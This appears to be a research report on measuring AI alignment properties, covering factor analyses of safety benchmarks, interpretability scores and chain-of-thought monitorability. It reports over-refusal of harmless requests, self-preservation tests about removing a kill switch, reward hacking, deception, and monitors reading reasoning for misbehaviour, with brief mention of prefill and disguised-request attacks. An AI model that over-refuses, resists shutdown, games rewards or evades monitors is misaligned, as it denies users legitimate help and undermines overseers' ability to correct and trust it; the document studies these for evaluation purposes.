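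A low G counts against using a single safety score, but it doesn't mean that the benchmarks are poor. The four benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. If these were separate properties, models would rank differently on them and G would be low, even if each were measured perfectly. G would also be low if they were one property measured by four inconsistent methods. With only one benchmark for each property, the analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

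According to the theory, adding questions doesn't reduce the error that arises when a judge favours some models over others, and only adding judges does. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes this error as an interaction between model and judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variance between models is 1, the interaction variance is 0.5, and the remaining error variance is 20 for a single question. With one judge and 100 questions, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 0.59. Ten times as many questions raise it only to 0.66, while three judges and the original 100 questions give 0.73.

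### How this affects correlations between properties

With the same invented numbers and very long tests, two tests of one property would correlate at 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, if they used different judges. Two tests of unrelated properties would correlate at 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, if they shared a judge that favoured the same models on both. The choice of judges would therefore make the single property look less unified than it is and the unrelated properties look connected.

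A low correlation between two properties is therefore weak evidence that they are separate, unless tests of each property agree with one another. Suppose two robustness tests correlate at 0.30, two ethicality tests also correlate at 0.30, and the robustness tests correlate with the ethicality tests at 0.25. Although 0.25 is low, it is close to the 0.30 or so we would expect if robustness and ethicality were the same property. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is 0.25 / 0.30, or 0.83, which is in the range that Rönkkö and Cho consider a marginal problem for treating two measures as distinct.

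Published results often lack the figures needed to tell whether benchmarks for the same property agree. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of only 0.22 between three agent-safety benchmarks across 18 models. The benchmarks cover different behaviours, so the low correlation could mean that those behaviours are separate or that the tests are inconsistent. The paper's only check against another test of the same behaviour included five models and was inconclusive. Small samples of models add to the uncertainty. The correlation between avoiding harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour as harmless was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 across all 18.

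A high correlation needs a similar check. If one judge graded both tests, the tester can regrade the same answers with a different judge for each test and see how much of the correlation remains. This takes little work, because the models don't have to answer again. Regrading won't remove the effect of a preference that both judges share, such as a liking for long answers, so a human or a program should grade at least one of the tests where possible.

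Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly built, because some safety concepts may have several dimensions. They compare this with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up scores for five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. These signs don't have to correlate with each other, and a weak correlation wouldn't be a reason to drop one. Robustness could also be a composite, in which case its correlation with ethicality would depend on which parts a test included and how much weight it gave them.

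Researchers can test whether a property has several parts or the tests are bad by measuring one narrow part in several ways. If jailbreak tests with different prompts and scorers agree with each other but not with AdvGLUE, robustness has at least two parts. If the jailbreak tests disagree among themselves, the tests are the more likely problem. The correlation of 0.842 for fraud suggests that separately built benchmarks can agree when the behaviour is specific enough, at least when the models tested differ greatly in safety.

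## One factor or several in safety and alignment scores

With scores on many tests, researchers can estimate how many underlying differences between models, called factors, would explain the correlations between scores. Their results differ. One study reports a single general alignment factor, another reports three, and a study of OpenAI's models found only weak correlations.

### How exploratory factor analysis works

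In exploratory factor analysis, researchers start with the correlations between tests and work out how many factors are needed to explain them. They don't specify in advance which factors affect which tests.

Petrova and Burden analysed scores for 37 behaviours. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 37. The first principal component captures as much of that total as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. The amount a component captures is its eigenvalue. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, which is 60.2 percent of the total.

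If the tests were unrelated and the panel of models were very large, every eigenvalue would be close to 1. In a small panel, some tests correlate by chance, so the largest eigenvalue can be well above 1. Parallel analysis allows for this by calculating eigenvalues from many sets of random, unrelated scores for the same number of models and tests. A factor counts as real only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. For 24 models and 37 behaviours, that threshold was 5.34 for the first eigenvalue, so a component could capture 14 percent of the variance by chance.

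Principal components summarise all the variance in the scores, including measurement error. Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variance that the tests share. One common version, the minimum-residual method, chooses the loadings that reproduce the observed correlations most closely.

With two or more factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, just as we can describe places on a map by compass directions or by the directions of the streets. Researchers use rotation to choose the set that is easiest to interpret, usually one where each test loads strongly on one factor and weakly on the others. An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate, which makes sense here because robustness and ethicality could be distinct but related. Researchers then name each factor based on the tests that load on it, which is a matter of interpretation.

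Correlated factors make it harder to tell whether there is one factor or several. If three factors all correlate at 0.7, a general factor above them can explain those correlations, and both descriptions will fit the same scores. The descriptions conflict more clearly when some factors are unrelated or opposed.

### Why a large first component can mislead

If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first eigenvalue is

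first eigenvalue = 1 + (k − 1)r

If 37 tests all correlate at 0.54, the average in Petrova and Burden's data, the first component has an eigenvalue of 20.4 and explains 55 percent of the variance. Its size therefore largely restates the average correlation, whatever caused it.

The invented matrix for two tests of robustness and two of ethicality, one multiple-choice and one judged in each pair, has eigenvalues of about 2.48, 0.78, 0.57 and 0.17. The first component explains 62 percent of the variance and all four tests load on it about equally, so someone could easily call it general alignment. The second component mainly separates multiple-choice tests from judged ones, and the third mainly separates robustness from ethicality. Parallel analysis would discard both because their eigenvalues are below 1.

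Petrova and Burden concede that one large component can also arise because developers apply similar training to many behaviours, even if each kind of training affects only one behaviour. We can't tell from a table of scores whether the component comes from similar training or from a single disposition inside the models.

### The two-parameter response model

In the simple form of item response theory that Desai and colleagues used, questions differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a:

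P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

When a model's trait level, θ, equals a question's difficulty, b, the model has a 50 percent chance of giving a safe answer. One unit above that point, the chance is 62 percent if the question's discrimination, a, is 0.5 and 88 percent if it is 2. A question with high discrimination therefore separates models above its difficulty from those below it more sharply than a question with low discrimination, which provides little information about any model.

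Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination varied roughly tenfold among the questions within each benchmark, but that the estimates are unstable when there are many questions and few models. When they used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating AdvBench questions, those questions kept only 28 percent of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68 percent.

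A good fit doesn't prove that a benchmark measures only one thing. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted one θ per AI model on each of six safety benchmarks. Rankings by θ correlated with rankings by simple safety score at 0.97 or higher, but a test that mixed several kinds of behaviour could also produce this result. To find out how many traits are needed to explain a test's scores, researchers have to compare statistical models with different numbers of θs. The paper describes safety benchmarks as covering varied harms, not a single competence.

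### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated one θ per model on each of eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates for 134 models. The table shows how the benchmarks grouped.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model |
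| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | LLM judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | Similarity to reference answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching |
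| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | Text matching |

One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The two-factor model scored 0.88 and the three-factor model 0.97 on an index that compares a factor model with the assumption that the tests are unrelated. Researchers usually look for at least 0.95 on this index. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two.

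Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the individual answers. Adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fitting, and adding a third improved them further, by about half as much. Two traits scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They therefore regard at least two factors as well established and the third as less certain.

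Another reason to doubt the third factor, contextual harm, is that it could partly be method variance, reflecting how the benchmarks are scored. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so it should group with HarmBench. Instead, it groups with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark scored by text matching, while language models score all four benchmarks on the refusal factor. Method variance is more plausible because Gringras found that matching refusal phrases agrees poorly with an LLM judge. Regrading the AdvBench answers with HarmBench's judge would test this explanation.

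Do-Not-Answer also rewards refusing harmful requests, but it falls under the same factor as TruthfulQA, so "truthfulness" is an uncertain name for that factor. The factor's correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with a single general factor. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65. The analysis didn't control for capability, and Petrova and Burden cite TruthfulQA as a benchmark that closely tracks it, so the truthfulness factor may partly reflect capability.

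### Refusal and over-refusal

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with each other at 0.89 and with OR-Bench-Hard at −0.67 to −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a plain average of the three benchmarks partly cancels out what they share. Desai and colleagues found the same opposition in their 53 models. Adding a second θ improved predictions by 0.062 for a refusal benchmark paired with an over-refusal benchmark, but by only 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks and 0.010 for two over-refusal benchmarks.

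These two results can be compatible, even though Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put refusal and over-refusal on one factor and Desai and colleagues needed two traits. The factor analysis allows negative loadings, so one factor can raise one score and lower another. In Desai and colleagues' model, a higher θ always raises the chance of a good score on both benchmarks, so two perfectly opposed tests would need separate θs even if they measured a single disposition.

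Refusal and over-refusal scores are strongly but not perfectly opposed. A model's refusals depend on its threshold, which is how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses, and on how well it recognises harm. Lowering the threshold makes a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, while better recognition improves both scores. If the models in a panel differ mainly in threshold, those that do well on refusal will do badly on over-refusal. If they differ mainly in recognition, the same models will do well on both. A mixture of the two differences could produce a correlation near zero.

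*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models. If strictness were the main difference between the models, the correlation should have been strongly negative. One model, Airavata, refused 40.70 percent of harmless requests but complied with 11.70 percent of harmful ones, which suggests poor recognition of harm.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies, because a correlation of −0.032 across 21 models has a confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.41, which excludes −0.70. Unreliable scoring might explain it. If the judges' agreement of 0.356 on borderline harmful compliance roughly reflects the reliability of that score, a true correlation of −0.70 would appear as about −0.42, just inside the interval.

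### Refusing different kinds of harm

Even tests that all reward refusal may need more than one factor to explain their scores. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the safety suite of HELM, the Stanford evaluation project. Three of its four benchmarks on harmful requests had average pass rates between 92 and 94 percent, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had an average of 67 percent.

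They hid a fifth of 81 AI models' answers to 398 HarmBench prompts, fitted response models to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. The three-trait version had separate θs for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It gave the actual result an average probability of 77 percent (a geometric mean), compared with 72 percent for the best version with a single θ.

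Copyright accounts for much of this. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised the text, not on whether it recognises a harmful request. After they removed the copyright prompts, two traits still predicted better than one, but raised the same average probability only from 74.6 to 75.7 percent. The two remaining traits are statistically distinguishable but would often lead to similar conclusions about a model.

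The same pair of LLM judges scored every HarmBench answer, so a change of scorer can't explain the separate traits. The judges may still treat copyright differently from other harms. In one earlier study, rewording a judge's instructions changed its copyright results far more than its results for any other harm.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a single dominant factor in answers to MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages covering 18 kinds of harm. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, and they treated a ratio above 3 as evidence of one dimension. This rule is lenient, because the invented matrix above would pass it with a ratio of about 3.2. XSafety, another multilingual set, had a ratio of 3.31, which the researchers call borderline.

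A further check supports a single factor for MultiJail. If each kind of harm had its own factor, prompts about the same harm would still correlate after accounting for a model's overall θ. The average remaining correlation was 0.027 within a harm category and 0.004 between categories, well below the 0.2 that usually indicates a problem.

The panel's 61 entries come from only 16 models, each run at up to four sampling settings that barely affect θ. Jailbreaks succeeded up to 28.1 percent of the time against Grok configurations, but at most 11.8 percent against configurations from other families. If a few configurations are less safe on nearly every kind of harm, they can produce a large first component by themselves. Because none of the prompts are harmless, the factor may also simply reflect how strict a model is.

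### A proposed general alignment factor

Petrova and Burden included a much wider range of behaviour. They found that 95.3 percent of the correlations between their 37 behaviours were positive, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. They compare this result to general intelligence and suggest that alignment may be one construct.

They base this on several indicators, including the positive correlations, the large first component and an internal consistency of 0.978. But these indicators are not independent. When scores are standardised, the standard formula for internal consistency depends only on the number of tests and their average correlation. For 37 tests and an average correlation of 0.54, it gives 0.978. Even an average of 0.20 would give 0.90, which many researchers would call excellent.

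The choice of behaviours also affects the component. Of the 37 behaviours, eight concern honesty, eight concern manipulation and only three concern robustness. Some are near-duplicates, such as "privacy" and "privacy protection". Strategic deception and preference falsification have the highest loading, at 0.963 each. Loadings average 0.907 for manipulation, 0.574 for robustness and 0.554 for corrigibility, so the component reflects manipulation more than any other category.

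Some loadings are low because the tests were easy. Every model scored between 4.22 and 4.94 on the behaviour named corrigibility, which loads at 0.468, so a factor had little variation to explain. But scores for resisting prefill attacks, where an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, ranged from 1.80 to 4.76. That behaviour loads at only 0.493, so the general component explains about a quarter of its variance. At least this kind of robustness seems partly independent of the general component.

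Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.113. One scenario tests whether the model would like people to remove its kill switch, and a model that supports keeping the switch scores 5 out of 5. The negative loading therefore means that models with better general scores did slightly worse on self-preservation, although one passage in the paper gives the opposite interpretation. With 24 models, a correlation of −0.113 is compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.3. The data show little connection between self-preservation and the general component, but they don't establish that the two are opposed.

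Petrova and Burden measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and found a correlation of 0.72 between capability and this factor. The confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so their estimate that capability explains 52 percent of the factor's variance is very uncertain. If the estimate is right and capability is unrelated to the other components, removing capability would reduce the first eigenvalue from 22.28 to about 10.7. That would still be about 42 percent of the remaining variance, so capability alone probably doesn't account for the factor.

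The judge is harder to rule out as an explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every behaviour, although Petrova and Burden had two other models regrade about 450 transcripts. The three judges broadly agreed on which answers were better, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.72 between Claude and the others, and Claude showed almost no favouritism toward Claude models. Its scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.84. But when asked which faults an answer had, Claude and the human raters rarely chose the same ones, with an agreement score of 0.11 out of 1. The scores may therefore still reflect the halo effect that Thorndike suspected in teachers' ratings, where a good general impression raises every score.

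### Thirty-three evaluations of one developer's models

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI compared 13 of the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations and found much less shared structure. The evaluations cover subjects such as deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and harmful requests.

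The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107. When each evaluation's scores were shuffled among the models 10,000 times, the middle 95 percent of the average correlations ranged from −0.019 to 0.029, so the observed correlation is unlikely to be chance and the evaluations do have something in common. The first component captured 28.2 percent of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 percent in the shuffled data.

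If every pair of evaluations correlated at 0.107, the earlier formula would give the first component only 13 percent of the variance. Its actual share is probably larger because some groups of evaluations correlate strongly and others don't. For example, two tests of whether a model admits that it lacks information agreed closely, but two reward-hacking tests did not. The component is associated with evaluations of deception, factual accuracy, health advice and sycophancy, so it may reflect honesty and accuracy more than alignment in general.

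Jagadeesh and colleagues then removed the effect of capability, measured as the average of science, mathematics and programming scores. The average correlation fell to 0.063, but the first component's share of the variance barely changed, at 28.8 percent. This can happen because a component can be large even if some scores fall as others rise. A better test of a general factor is whether it predicts evaluations not used to construct it. A component based on the other 32 evaluations had an average correlation of 0.288 with the remaining one, or 0.165 after removing the effect of capability. Both figures are above chance, but a correlation of 0.165 corresponds to only about 3 percent of the variance in ranks.

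Because of the shared structure, the researchers tried training broad beneficial traits. That experiment is more direct evidence about whether the behaviours are linked.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Tests | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24 from nine developers | 37 behaviours | One LLM judge | First component 60 percent |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 from many developers | Eight benchmarks | Differs by benchmark | One factor 47 percent, three factors 77 percent |
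| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13 from OpenAI | 33 evaluations | Differs by evaluation | First component 28 percent |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 at up to four settings | Harmful prompts in ten languages | One LLM judge | One dominant factor |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 from several developers | HarmBench | Two LLM judges, averaged | More than one factor |

The choice of tests could explain much of the disagreement. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, the average correlation among five harm benchmarks is 0.57, close to Petrova and Burden's 0.54. Among all eight, which include over-refusal and truthfulness, it is 0.10, close to the OpenAI figure of 0.107. Both calculations use the same models, so the drop comes from the change of tests. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is specifically about refusing harmless requests, so their analysis had little chance of finding the trade-off.

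The two studies that found one dominant factor each relied on a single main judge. Scoring methods varied in the OpenAI study, which would tend to lower the correlations. But HarmBench used the same judges throughout, and more than one factor was still needed to explain its scores, so a common judge doesn't guarantee a single factor.

The panels also differ in how many developers they cover, which may matter even more. Petrova and Burden's three Anthropic models have average scores from 4.33 to 4.66, and their three Mistral models from 2.92 to 3.16. If some developers put more work into every kind of safety training, their models will score higher on everything, and this will look like a general factor. The models in the OpenAI panel all come from one developer, and the correlations are much weaker. However, those 13 models may also differ less in safety, which would weaken the correlations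 even if a general factor existed. Repeating Petrova and Burden's analysis on the differences between models from the same developer would help, but three or four models per developer are too few.

Capability probably explains some but not all of the general factor. It explained about half of Petrova and Burden's factor, and removing it reduced the average correlation among the OpenAI evaluations by about two fifths. We can't tell from either result how much of the remainder comes from a disposition inside the models and how much from what their developers chose to train.

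### How the factors relate to the four properties

None of these factors corresponds closely to a single RICE property. Refusal strictness is closest to ethicality, since a model that refuses to help with fraud is respecting a social norm. But the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests rewritten in a different style, is on the same factor, and it measures robustness under Ji and colleagues' definition. The scores on these tests therefore give no reason to separate resistance to disguised harmful requests from refusal of plain ones. Strictness could also lower a model's controllability score.

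Truthfulness also relates to more than one of the four properties. Ji and colleagues treat honesty about a system's reasoning as a route to interpretability, but TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A model could answer every TruthfulQA question correctly and still hide why it rejected a loan application. Deceiving a user is also an ethical failure, so a broader honesty factor might belong to both interpretability and ethicality.

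Contextual harm mostly reflects ethicality, unless it is a product of text matching. The copyright trait in HarmBench partly reflects ethicality, but if Stewart and colleagues are right about memorisation, it depends largely on something outside all four properties.

Petrova and Burden's general factor covers parts of robustness, controllability and ethicality. It is most closely associated with not deceiving or manipulating people, and much less closely with resisting prefill attacks or accepting shutdown. Because those associations are weaker, a study with more tests of robustness and controllability might find a separate factor for either. Three robustness behaviours and five corrigibility behaviours, some with scores near the maximum, are not enough to tell. Interpretability had even less chance of appearing as a factor, because none of the five studies measured whether people can understand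 how a model works internally.

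## Interpretability scores and their relation to the other properties

Interpretability is the hardest of the four properties to score for a whole model, because the score also depends on the tool that produces the explanation and on the person or program that reads it. If a bank clerk can't tell from an explanation why a model rejected a loan application, the model may be hard to understand, the explanation may be bad, or the clerk may have read it carelessly.

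*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the improvement in people's predictions of what a model will do:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If a clerk correctly predicts 60 percent of the model's decisions without explanations and 75 percent with them, the interpretability score is the difference, 0.15. A more experienced clerk who already predicts 80 percent without explanations might gain only 0.05 from the same explanations, although the model hasn't changed.

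### Predicting what activates a unit

Researchers have scored image classifiers by how well people understand their units, the small parts of a network that each respond to some pattern. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, picked about 84 units at random from each of nine models. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then guessed which of two new images activates it more. A model's score is the share of correct guesses, so 0.5 is chance.

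All nine models scored about 0.8 when the examples were photographs. But the two new images were the most extreme cases in a very large collection, and scores dropped sharply when the researchers chose slightly less extreme ones for two of the models. Computer-generated images made to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did, and people using them scored close to chance on the harder task.

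Testing every unit of a single model this way would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. It calculates the probability of a correct guess as

p = σ(α[(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, E⁺ and E⁻ are the two sets of examples, and s is the average similarity between an image and a set. The function σ turns the result into a probability p, and α sets how strongly p depends on the similarities. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

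The program's scores for whole models had a correlation of 0.98 with people's scores. That comparison included two models in several settings, some harder than others, which widened the range of scores and probably raised the correlation. For individual units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human scores allows. The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91.

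### Learned features in language models

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *SAEBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether automatically written descriptions fit an autoencoder's features, and whether researchers can use the features for tasks such as removing a spurious correlation.

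These scores measure the autoencoder as much as the model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), for example, compares 30 autoencoders on each of three language models. To get one score for a model, a researcher would have to choose one autoencoder or average the scores of many.

Readers agree fairly well about which features are clear. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and language models looked for the one text in a group that didn't fit a feature. Across 56 features, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, but only 0.64 with that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Other choices may affect the scores more than the choice of reader. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) rescored the same features with four collections of text, different models writing the descriptions, and paraphrased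 descriptions, and concludes that such choices dominate the variance in the scores.

### Faithful explanations

Other measures use a language model's written explanations of its own decisions. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, such as the postcode in the loan example.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 models by adding a word to a question and checking whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. An older score counted only how often explanations mentioned words that changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire question. The paper's main score also counts mentions of words that didn't change the answer. It ranges from 0.5, for explanations that don't distinguish the two kinds of word, to 1.

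Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help other language models predict a model's behaviour. A predictor might learn that a model diagnosed heart disease in one patient, and then have to guess its diagnosis for a patient who differs in age. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

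An explanation that raises a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent delivers a third of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, this score ranged from 11 to 37 percent, averaged over five predictors. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong.

### Monitorability

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour, for example from its chain of thought. OpenAI, where they work, reports monitorability scores for its recent reasoning models.

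Monitorability differs from faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that uses 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. Its reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that also knows 2 × 2 = 4 can follow it. Conversely, reasoning that includes everything relevant is useless to a monitor that can't understand it.

There are three kinds of test. The first adds an influence, such as a hint, and measures whether the monitor can detect its effect on the answer. The second checks whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a problem. The third checks whether the reasoning predicts a property of the final answer, such as a false claim to have finished a task.

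Scoring the first kind has to allow for hinted answers the model would have given anyway. Suppose a hint raises the share of runs with that answer from 20 to 80 percent. The hint then accounts for 60 of the 80 points, or 0.75 of the hinted answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates the score by dividing the monitor's detection rate by this fraction and capping the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 60 percent of the hinted answers to the hint scores 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80.

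The score is unreliable when the influence has little effect. If a hint does nothing, it will still seem to work on about half of the questions by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an effect that doesn't exist. In one OpenAI training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test where instructions encourage deliberately wrong answers. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped responding to the instructions. They now use some runs to select questions where the influence works and the rest to calculate the score.

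### Whether the measures agree

In the human experiment on image classifiers, people often understood a unit well from photographs but not from generated images. Units' scores on the two kinds of image correlated moderately in a few models, but there was no general trend.

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, from 12 open models. A program that looks for set phrases classified the reasoning as faithful in 74.4 percent of them. The same program with three language models as backup gave 82.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7 percent. The last two graders' rankings of the models correlated at 0.67, and Qwen3.5-27B was first in one and seventh in the other.

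The graders disagreed most about hints that attributed the wrong answer to someone such as a professor. The program with backup accepted 883 explanations that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the program rejected. Young's explanation is that some graders accept any mention of the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer. If we treat 0.67 as a rough estimate of reliability, a true correlation of 0.50 between faithfulness and a perfectly measured property would appear as 0.41.

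Reasoning can also be readable without being informative. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much individual steps affect the final answer and found that, when the answer is correct, the text of the steps gives hardly any indication of which ones mattered. A model could therefore score well on the first paper's measures even if its reasoning were a poor indication of what produced the answer.

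None of these studies scores the same models on both their internal units and their written reasoning. The unit scores come from image classifiers, most of which don't produce text. We therefore can't calculate the most important convergent correlation, the one between these two main kinds of interpretability, which may be different properties.

### Capability and size

The measures also give different answers about whether more capable models are more interpretable.

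| Measure | Models | Relation to capability or size |
|---|---|---|
| People predicting unit activity | 9 image classifiers | No improvement with size, training data or accuracy |
| Program predicting unit activity | 835 image classifiers | Correlation of about −0.5 with accuracy |
| Explanations mention words that mattered | 75 language models | Improves with accuracy, and with size within families |
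| Explanations help predict behaviour | 18 language models | Improves with size in Qwen 3 and mostly in Gemma 3, no clear trend in closed models |

Zimmermann and colleagues' automated scores also fell during the training of a single classifier. The average unit score rose to about 0.93 in the first pass through the training data, then declined slowly as accuracy continued to improve. The different designs of newer models therefore do not fully explain the negative correlation across models.

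For written explanations, part of the improvement may come from small models that can barely explain anything. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that each doubling in size adds 11.9 percentage points of faithfulness. That rate can't continue for long because the scale ends at 100. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the relationship with size no longer holds above a modest level of capability.

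Siegel and colleagues add that their questions require only common sense. When a model is accurate, the true explanation of its answer is therefore usually also the one that sounds best. The result may not carry over to cases where the true explanation would look bad.

Monitorability may fall as capability rises. *MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,514 cases and found that monitorability tended to be lower in more capable models, and lower in closed models than in open ones. If explanations become more faithful with capability while reasoning becomes harder to monitor, a study that adjusted interpretability scores for capability would correct them in opposite directions depending on whether it measured faithfulness or monitorability.

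### Robust classifiers and readable gradients

The best-known link between interpretability and another property is with robustness, in image classifiers. A classifier's input gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would change the score for a class. Displayed as a picture, the gradient should highlight the parts of the image that most affect the score. For an ordinary classifier it usually looks like noise, but after adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on images altered to cause mistakes, it often shows the outline of the object.

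*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) found the same effect with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over noisy copies of an image. The effect therefore isn't specific to adversarial training. It doesn't require much robustness either, since *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found readable gradients in classifiers that were trained against only very small changes and were not highly robust.

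*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers one explanation for why people find the gradients of robust classifiers easier to read. People don't notice the tiny changes that fool an ordinary classifier, so a classifier that also ignores them works more like human vision.

There is also a geometric explanation, which is exact for the simplest classifiers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Its gradient is just the list of weights, w. The smallest change to the image that flips the decision has length

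d = |w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For a given image, then, the decision is hardest to flip when the gradient points in the same direction as the image or directly opposite, which means that it looks like the image or its negative. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that the link between robustness and this alignment is stronger in networks that behave more like this simple case.

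Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation for deep networks. Most possible grids of pixels look like static, and realistic images make up a tiny part of them. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slightly different ear on a dog, keep it realistic, while others add static. The gradient therefore has two components at right angles:

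‖gradient‖² = ‖realistic part‖² + ‖static part‖²

Training for robustness penalises both the realistic part and the static part. The classifier can lose the static part without becoming less accurate, but it needs some of the realistic part to tell dogs from cats. It therefore loses the static part first, and what remains looks like the object.

This account also predicts that too much robustness should make gradients less meaningful, because the classifier starts to ignore realistic changes as well. In classifiers trained for many levels of robustness, Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients became more meaningful up to an intermediate level, then less meaningful as accuracy fell. The correlation between robustness and meaningful gradients therefore depends on which models are compared. It would be positive among weakly and moderately robust classifiers, but could be negative among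 moderately and extremely robust ones.

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) found that the link also holds in reverse, since classifiers trained to have meaningful gradients became more robust to attacks. By this measure of interpretability, interpretability and robustness are hard to separate even within one model.

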